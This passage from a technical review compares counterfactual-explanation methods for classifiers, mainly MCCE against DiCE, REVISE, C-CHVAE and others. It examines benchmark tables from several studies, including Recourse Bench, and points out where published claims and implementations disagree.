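Most of the methods in the last column failed in some other way. Only 25% of AR-LIME's counterfactuals and 48% of those from Wachter's method were valid. C-CHVAE, FACE and REVISE changed more than one of the two fixed features on average. If the bank needs valid counterfactuals that don't change age or sex, it can choose between CEM (CEM-VAE had the same results), Growing Spheres, the baseline and MCCE. MCCE did better than Growing Spheres on everything except time. CEM made smaller changes than MCCE, but it changed 4.94 features, about twice as many. The baseline had a better feasibility score than MCCE (0.13) and took less than two minutes, but its L1 was three times as large as MCCE's.

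Of the methods compared with MCCE, DiCE is the hardest to judge. Its counterfactuals were always valid, seldom changed a fixed feature and altered only 1.56 features on average, but its feasibility score of 0.47 was among the worst. For a 39-year-old in the Adult dataset, it changed only the working week, from 40 hours to 97. For a borrower in the Give Me Some Credit dataset, it raised the debt ratio from 0 to 1,097. On sparsity alone, these counterfactuals would rank above MCCE's.

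The results on Give Me Some Credit were similar. MCCE changed 3.96 features, with an L1 of 0.40 and a feasibility score of 0.12, and took 35 minutes.

Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that no method was a clear winner and that MCCE did consistently well on the most important scores. That is fair, but two of their more specific statements don't match their table. They write that, among the methods that passed their checks on validity and violations, MCCE came second on every score where it wasn't first, but on Give Me Some Credit both Growing Spheres (0.19) and CEM (0.38) had a lower L1 than MCCE. They also write that MCCE beat the baseline on every score, but on both data sets the baseline had better feasibility and yNN scores and was at least ten times as fast.

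### Six rivals and four data sets in 2024

For the journal version, Redelmeier and colleagues kept only rivals designed to return plausible records, namely C-CHVAE, CEM-VAE, CLUE, CRUDS, FACE and REVISE. They explained 1,000 people from each of Adult, Give Me Some Credit and FICO, and 200 from German Credit. The classifier was again a neural network with three hidden layers, and MCCE now conditioned on the decision and drew only 1,000 rows per person. The table compares MCCE with the best rival on each score:

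| Data set | L0, MCCE | L0, best rival | L1, MCCE | L1, best rival | Seconds, MCCE | Seconds, fastest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2.70 | 5.54 (REVISE) | 0.56 | 1.13 (REVISE) | 15.0 | 86.3 (C-CHVAE) |
| Give Me Some Credit | 4.52 | 8.36 (REVISE) | 0.61 | 0.70 (REVISE) | 19.6 | 94.4 (C-CHVAE) |
| German Credit | 3.62 | 7.56 (REVISE) | 1.90 | 2.28 (REVISE) | 3.7 | 12.9 (C-CHVAE) |
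| FICO | 12.67 | 19.11 (FACE) | 1.95 | 1.64 (REVISE) | 15.5 | 16.4 (C-CHVAE) |

On all four data sets, MCCE found a valid counterfactual for everyone and changed no fixed features. C-CHVAE was the only other method that did both. REVISE, which came closest to MCCE on most scores, took 8,400 seconds on the Adult data set.

REVISE had a lower average L1 distance than MCCE on FICO, although Redelmeier and colleagues write in the abstract that MCCE outperforms the other methods on all common metrics. REVISE returned a counterfactual for only 926 of the 1,000 people, who might have been the easier cases. But the other 74 would have needed an average L1 of about 5.8, more than three times the average for the 926, to raise REVISE's average to MCCE's. REVISE therefore probably did make smaller changes on FICO, although it spread them over nearly every feature.

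Much of MCCE's lead on Adult seems to come from the search. Even without the decision variable, MCCE had a lower L0 and L1 at K = 1,000 than any rival, though 26 people got no counterfactual. MCCE picks the sparsest of many valid records, which directly optimises L0 and L1, and the six rivals have no such step. The size of the candidate table matters too. Redelmeier and colleagues write that MCCE beats every rival on L0 and L1 even at K = 10, but its L1 there is 1.59, worse than REVISE's 1.13. MCCE needs about 50 rows per person to match REVISE's L1.

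The choice of competing methods and scores affects the result more than the hardware or settings. In the preprint, C-CHVAE, FACE and REVISE all had better feasibility scores than MCCE on both data sets. The 2024 paper compares MCCE with these methods because they are designed to produce plausible counterfactuals, but reports no feasibility, yNN or redundancy for any method. Redelmeier and colleagues tested the plausibility of MCCE's generated rows separately and did not run the same tests on the other methods. They also left out DiCE, CEM and the search through real records, the strongest competitors in 2021. The 2024 results therefore show that MCCE gives sparser and usually closer counterfactuals than the six competing methods, but not that it gives more plausible ones.

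Other choices worked against MCCE or had little effect. Reducing every categorical feature to two values hid one of MCCE's advantages. With the original categories in Adult, MCCE's L0 rose from 2.70 to 3.14 and its L1 from 0.56 to 0.90, but there are no results from other methods to compare with these figures. There are also none for the random forest test, where MCCE had an L0 of 2.48 and an L1 of 0.42. C-CHVAE should also be able to explain a random forest, but CARLA has no gradient-free version of it. The other methods also had the advantage of a graphics card.

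The competing methods used CARLA's default settings, except CLUE. Redelmeier and colleagues changed its settings for FICO and German Credit so that it would find more counterfactuals, but it still returned only 99 for FICO. MCCE's trees also used settings close to the defaults of an existing package, so neither MCCE nor its competitors were tuned much. Careful tuning of REVISE might close the small 0.09 gap in L1 on Give Me Some Credit, but probably not the twofold gap in L0 on Adult.

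Redelmeier and colleagues also inspected the Adult counterfactuals by hand. Most methods changed the same three features (census weight, education level and capital gain), but by different amounts. C-CHVAE made small changes to nearly every feature, while FACE made larger changes to fewer features. The researchers write that MCCE raised the education level for every person, but it stays at 10 in the only MCCE record they print, so there must be exceptions.

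### A contrary result and its origin

In the CounterFlowNet paper, Furman and colleagues report a validity of only 30.63% for MCCE on Adult, which contradicts these results. In the same table, MCCE found at least one valid counterfactual for only 74.76% of people.

Furman and colleagues do not seem to have run MCCE. Every figure they give for it, on all four data sets in that table, matches one published by Vo, Zhao and colleagues (2022) in *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations*, and so do their figures for the other competing methods. We therefore have to look for the explanation in the earlier experiment.

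Vo and colleagues introduced L2C (Learning to Counter), which divides each numerical feature into at most four ranges holding about equal numbers of people. One neural network gives each changeable feature a probability for every range or category, and a second gives the probability that the feature changes at all. Training pushes the sampled records towards the desired decision and penalises the expected number of changes. Vo and colleagues compared L2C with DiCE, MCCE and COPA (a gradient method for linear classifiers), and averaged the results over five classifiers trained from different starting points. Each method had up to five minutes per person to produce 100 counterfactuals.

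Two of their data sets concern education. Graduate Admission covers 500 applications to master's programmes, and Student Performance covers 649 pupils at two Portuguese schools. MCCE's results were:

| Data set | Valid records | People with a valid record | Features left unchanged | Share of features that are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 48.7% | 100% | 28.8% | 20.0% |
| Adult | 30.6% | 74.8% | 24.9% | 30.8% |
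| Graduate Admission | 43.8% | 84.6% | 17.4% | 14.3% |
| Student Performance | 61.0% | 93.1% | 26.0% | 38.6% |

The four ranges per feature are probably not the explanation, because Vo and colleagues say they put numerical features into ranges only for L2C. The other methods and the classifiers worked with the original numbers. Furman and colleagues describe the benchmark differently, writing that it puts all numerical features into ranges before training the classifier.

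The number of counterfactuals per person doesn't explain the result either, because MCCE could return 100 valid records for most people by taking the best 100 rows from a large table. The validity of 30.6% means the test included rows that MCCE's last step would have removed. Vo and colleagues describe that step correctly in their review of earlier work, but their program apparently did not apply it.

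The version of the method probably matters too. Vo and colleagues cite the 2021 preprint, in which MCCE did not condition on the decision. The 30.6% is close to the 25% of generated rows that were distinct and valid when Redelmeier and colleagues switched off the decision variable on Adult, as expected for unfiltered rows from the older version. The match is rough because Vo and colleagues also explained people who already had the desired label, with the undesired label as the target.

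The last two columns point to a further problem. If a method never changes the fixed features, the share of features it leaves unchanged must be at least the share that is fixed. MCCE fell below this minimum on Adult and Student Performance, and Vo and colleagues conclude that it fails to respect fixed features. But MCCE as published can't change them, because it copies their values into every row before sampling anything. Either the program let the trees generate the fixed features, or the score counted some unchanged values as changed, for example because of rounding when the program converted scaled numbers back.

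On Adult, MCCE's records changed about 75% of each person's features, yet two valid records for the same person differed from each other in fewer than 5% of features. Independent draws from the trees should differ much more, so the program may have returned the same few rows repeatedly.

Together, these signs suggest that the test measured unfiltered output from an altered or faulty version of MCCE, so it is weak evidence of how the published method would rank. MCCE fits one set of trees for everyone, but Furman and colleagues describe it as building a local model around the person, so they probably had no reason to find the figures suspicious.

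Reusing the figures also makes CounterFlowNet's lead in that table hard to judge. Furman and colleagues drew ten records per person for their own method, while the rivals produced 100. If Furman and colleagues trained their classifiers on ranges, as they describe, CounterFlowNet and its rivals also explained different classifiers. Ranges make it easier to leave a feature unchanged, because a move from 45 to 49 thousand doesn't count as a change if both fall in the same income range.

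Furman and colleagues did run the rivals themselves in a second experiment, which did not include MCCE. It covers five data sets with original numbers and a neural network classifier, and uses a single random seed. On Adult, where lower is better in every column, they found:

| Method | Distance on numerical features | Categorical features changed | Numerical features moved by more than 5% of range | Outlier score (log of LOF) |
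|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFlowNet | 0.19 | 27% | 36% | 0.20 |
| DiCE, real records | 0.44 | 5% | 50% | 0.17 |
| C-CHVAE | 0.50 | 6% | 98% | 0.22 |
| DiCoFlex | 0.85 | 49% | 97% | 0.31 |

CounterFlowNet makes the smallest changes to numerical features but changes about five times as many categories as DiCE. On a bank marketing data set, it also has the worst outlier score of the four methods (0.21, against 0.11 for DiCE). The methods were apparently free to change any feature, since age accounts for 18% of CounterFlowNet's changes on Adult. Holding age fixed, as Redelmeier and colleagues do, would have made the task harder for all four.

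### An outside test of privacy

Vo and colleagues also tested how easily an attacker could link counterfactuals to real people. Their main measure was the share of counterfactuals that match exactly one record in an outside file, presumably on identifying features such as age and sex. For German Credit, the share was 26.6% for MCCE, 23.7% for the random-search version of DiCE and 0.2% for L2C. For Adult, the shares were 1.8%, 3.3% and 0%.

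These rates for MCCE are higher than the 1% of exact copies that Redelmeier and colleagues found in both data sets, because a match on a few identifying features is much more common than a match on a whole record. The German Credit test is also unusually favourable to the attacker, because the outside file was another version of the same data and contained the same people. L2C's low rates come mostly from its ranges, which make an exact match on a number unlikely. Vo and colleagues converted the outside file to the same ranges before matching, so the comparison allows for an attacker who knows them. The MCCE figures come from the same questionable program as the validity scores, so the published method has still not had a proper linkage test.

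### Reproducing published results

In *Recourse Bench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) checked their implementation of each method against the paper that introduced it, because faulty implementations would make the comparison unreliable. The benchmark has 27 methods, which they say is more than any earlier one. It doesn't include MCCE, but adding it should be fairly easy because a new method needs only one function to fit it and one to return counterfactuals.

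Ahmed and colleagues had the original code and data for 18 of the methods, only the data for two, and neither in usable form for seven. They reran experiments from the papers and counted a result as reproduced if it came within 15% of the published figure.

They could do this for 15 methods, and 517 of the 725 published figures (71%) passed. The share was 73% for methods with the original code and data, and 47% for the two with only the data. It also varied by method. All 32 figures passed for CFVAE, a neural generator that learns rules such as "age can't fall", but only half of the 72 passed for ROAR, a gradient method meant to survive changes to the classifier. For Growing Spheres, one figure in four passed.

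The benchmark also measures disagreement with a coefficient of variation corrected for small samples:

$$CV^* = \left(1 + \frac{1}{4n}\right)\frac{s}{|m|}$$

Here $n$ is the number of values, $m$ their mean and $s$ their standard deviation. One sparsity figure was published as 0.093 and reproduced as 0.068. With $n = 2$, the mean is 0.0805 and the standard deviation 0.0177, so $CV^*$ is 1.125 × 0.0177 / 0.0805 = 0.247. If one of the two values is zero, $CV^*$ is always 1.591, however small the other is. The largest $CV^*$ for five methods is exactly 1.591, so their worst disagreements may be between zero and a tiny value.

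For the other 12 methods, Ahmed and colleagues had no usable published figures or could only check the idea on a small invented example. These 12 include most of the methods MCCE was compared with in 2024. Of the six compared methods considered here, CEM-VAE is not in the benchmark. The original code and data were not available for CRUDS, FACE and REVISE, and there were no precise figures to compare with for C-CHVAE. Only CLUE had a numerical check, and two of its four figures passed. It is therefore uncertain whether the versions of these methods that MCCE beat were as good as the originals.

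### Rankings in Recourse Bench

Ahmed and colleagues then compared the methods on four data sets, explaining the predictions for up to 50 people in each. They conclude that no method is best in every case. The table gives some results for a neural network on the Adult data set. Lower is better in the last three columns.

| Method | Valid | Columns changed, of 51 | Distance from the person | Distance to real records |
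|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGS | 100% | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| APAS | 100% | 3.5 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| RBR | 100% | 51.0 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| CFRL | 100% | 11.0 | 2.61 | 0.15 |
| C-CHVAE | 100% | 6.5 | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| DiCE | 100% | 10.0 | 2.16 | 1.42 |
| Wachter | 44% | 3.8 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| REVISE | 36% | 5.2 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| CRUDS | 34% | 10.1 | 2.44 | 0.30 |

CoGS is designed to produce sparse counterfactuals, while APAS and RBR are designed to produce counterfactuals that stay valid when the classifier changes. CFRL trains a generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good records. Its counterfactuals are the closest to the real data but far from each person's original record. CoGS changes only one column, but its counterfactuals are farther from real records. With 50 people, a validity near 40% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the order of the last three rows is uncertain.

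Changes are counted by column in the encoded table, so a change of occupation, which switches one column off and another on, counts as two. Ahmed and colleagues call the distance to the nearest real records yNN, while other papers call it feasibility.

Ahmed and colleagues also don't score constraint violations, although such a score seems necessary. RBR changed all 51 columns. The paper's description implies that the encoded table includes age and sex, which are fixed, and if so, RBR changed both for everyone. On COMPAS, the data set about reoffending, four methods changed all seven columns when the classifier was linear. Ahmed and colleagues describe age group, race and sex as fixed in this data set, yet they take the result to mean that a person must alter every changeable feature.

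Many methods did worse with a neural network than with a linear classifier. On COMPAS, validity fell from 100% to 38% for CFVAE and from 100% to 0% for LARR, a method that balances keeping changes to the input small against staying valid if the classifier later changes. Results from linear classifiers alone can therefore be a poor guide to how a method will do on other classifiers.

The benchmark's test of robustness also has a flaw. Ahmed and colleagues train one classifier on German Credit and a "future" one on South German Credit, then measure the share of counterfactuals that are valid for both. With neural networks, this share ranged from 34% to 100% across seven methods built for robustness, with LARR the highest. But South German Credit is a corrected version of the same file, not a record of later borrowers. The test is useful for measuring whether counterfactuals stay valid after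 the data is corrected, but it doesn't measure whether they stay valid after the economy changes.

### Results that depend on the study

Some methods appear in several of these comparisons, so readers can check whether the results agree. The table gives the share of valid counterfactuals on Adult with a neural network classifier.

| Method | MCCE preprint, 2021 | MCCE paper, 2024 | Recourse Bench, 2026 |
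|---|---|---|---|
| C-CHVAE | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DiCE | 100% | – | 100% |
| Wachter | 48% | – | 44% |
| REVISE | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| CRUDS | 40% | 100% | 34% |

The results in the first three rows agree well. REVISE, the strongest competing method in the 2024 paper, produced valid counterfactuals for only about a third of people in Recourse Bench. CRUDS failed for most people in two of the studies but for no one in the third.

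Distances vary too, even between the two MCCE papers. REVISE's L1 on Adult fell from 2.97 to 1.13, presumably because CARLA's code had changed. MCCE's lead shrank from a factor of nine to a factor of two. FACE, which returns real records and trains no generator, had an L1 of about 3.3 both times. Results for neural generators seem to depend much more on the implementation than results for searches of real data do.

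The comparisons conflict most clearly on C-CHVAE's plausibility. It had the best feasibility score on Adult in the preprint and a high density in the CEL benchmark. In Recourse Bench, its counterfactuals for the neural network on Adult were the third farthest from real records among 24 methods. Differences in encoding probably contribute, since the preprint used two values per category and Recourse Bench used a separate column for each.

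Categorical features also explain part of another gap. In the 2024 MCCE paper, C-CHVAE changed an average of 7.76 features on Adult. At most five of those can be numerical, so it changed at least 2.7 categorical features on average. In the second experiment of Furman and colleagues, it changed about 0.5.

Run times carry over least well from one study to another. REVISE took 8.4 seconds per person on a graphics card in the 2024 paper and less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop processor in Recourse Bench. It also failed more often in Recourse Bench, so it may have stopped searching sooner. Still, the difference is far larger than most of the gaps between methods, so MCCE's 560-fold speed advantage over REVISE on Adult can't be taken as a property of the two methods.

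### Results that hold across studies

No study has found a method that is best on every score. Pawelczyk and colleagues, Redelmeier and colleagues in 2021, and Ahmed and colleagues all report this, and Guo and colleagues found no method that both kept changes small and produced few invalid counterfactuals. Most of these studies also find that counterfactuals closer to the person tend to be farther from real records, although some methods do badly on both.

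C-CHVAE changes nearly all numerical features. It changed all 22 changeable features in FICO. In the second experiment of Furman and colleagues, it moved at least 94% of numerical features by more than 5% of their range on all five data sets, so tiny rounding differences don't explain the high counts.

The evidence also fairly consistently favours searching many records. Redelmeier and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which Guidotti found that instance-based methods did best on all the properties he tested. In both MCCE papers, choosing the sparsest of many valid rows gave fewer changes on every data set than any of the neural methods designed for plausibility. The exception is CEM-VAE, whose 2021 results are really those of CEM.

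The evidence for how MCCE ranks against other methods comes almost entirely from its developers' own tests. The one outside comparison, by Vo and colleagues, did not run the published method correctly, and Furman and colleagues copied their results. Recourse Bench could settle how MCCE ranks by adding it and the search through real records, and scoring both for feasibility and constraint violations.
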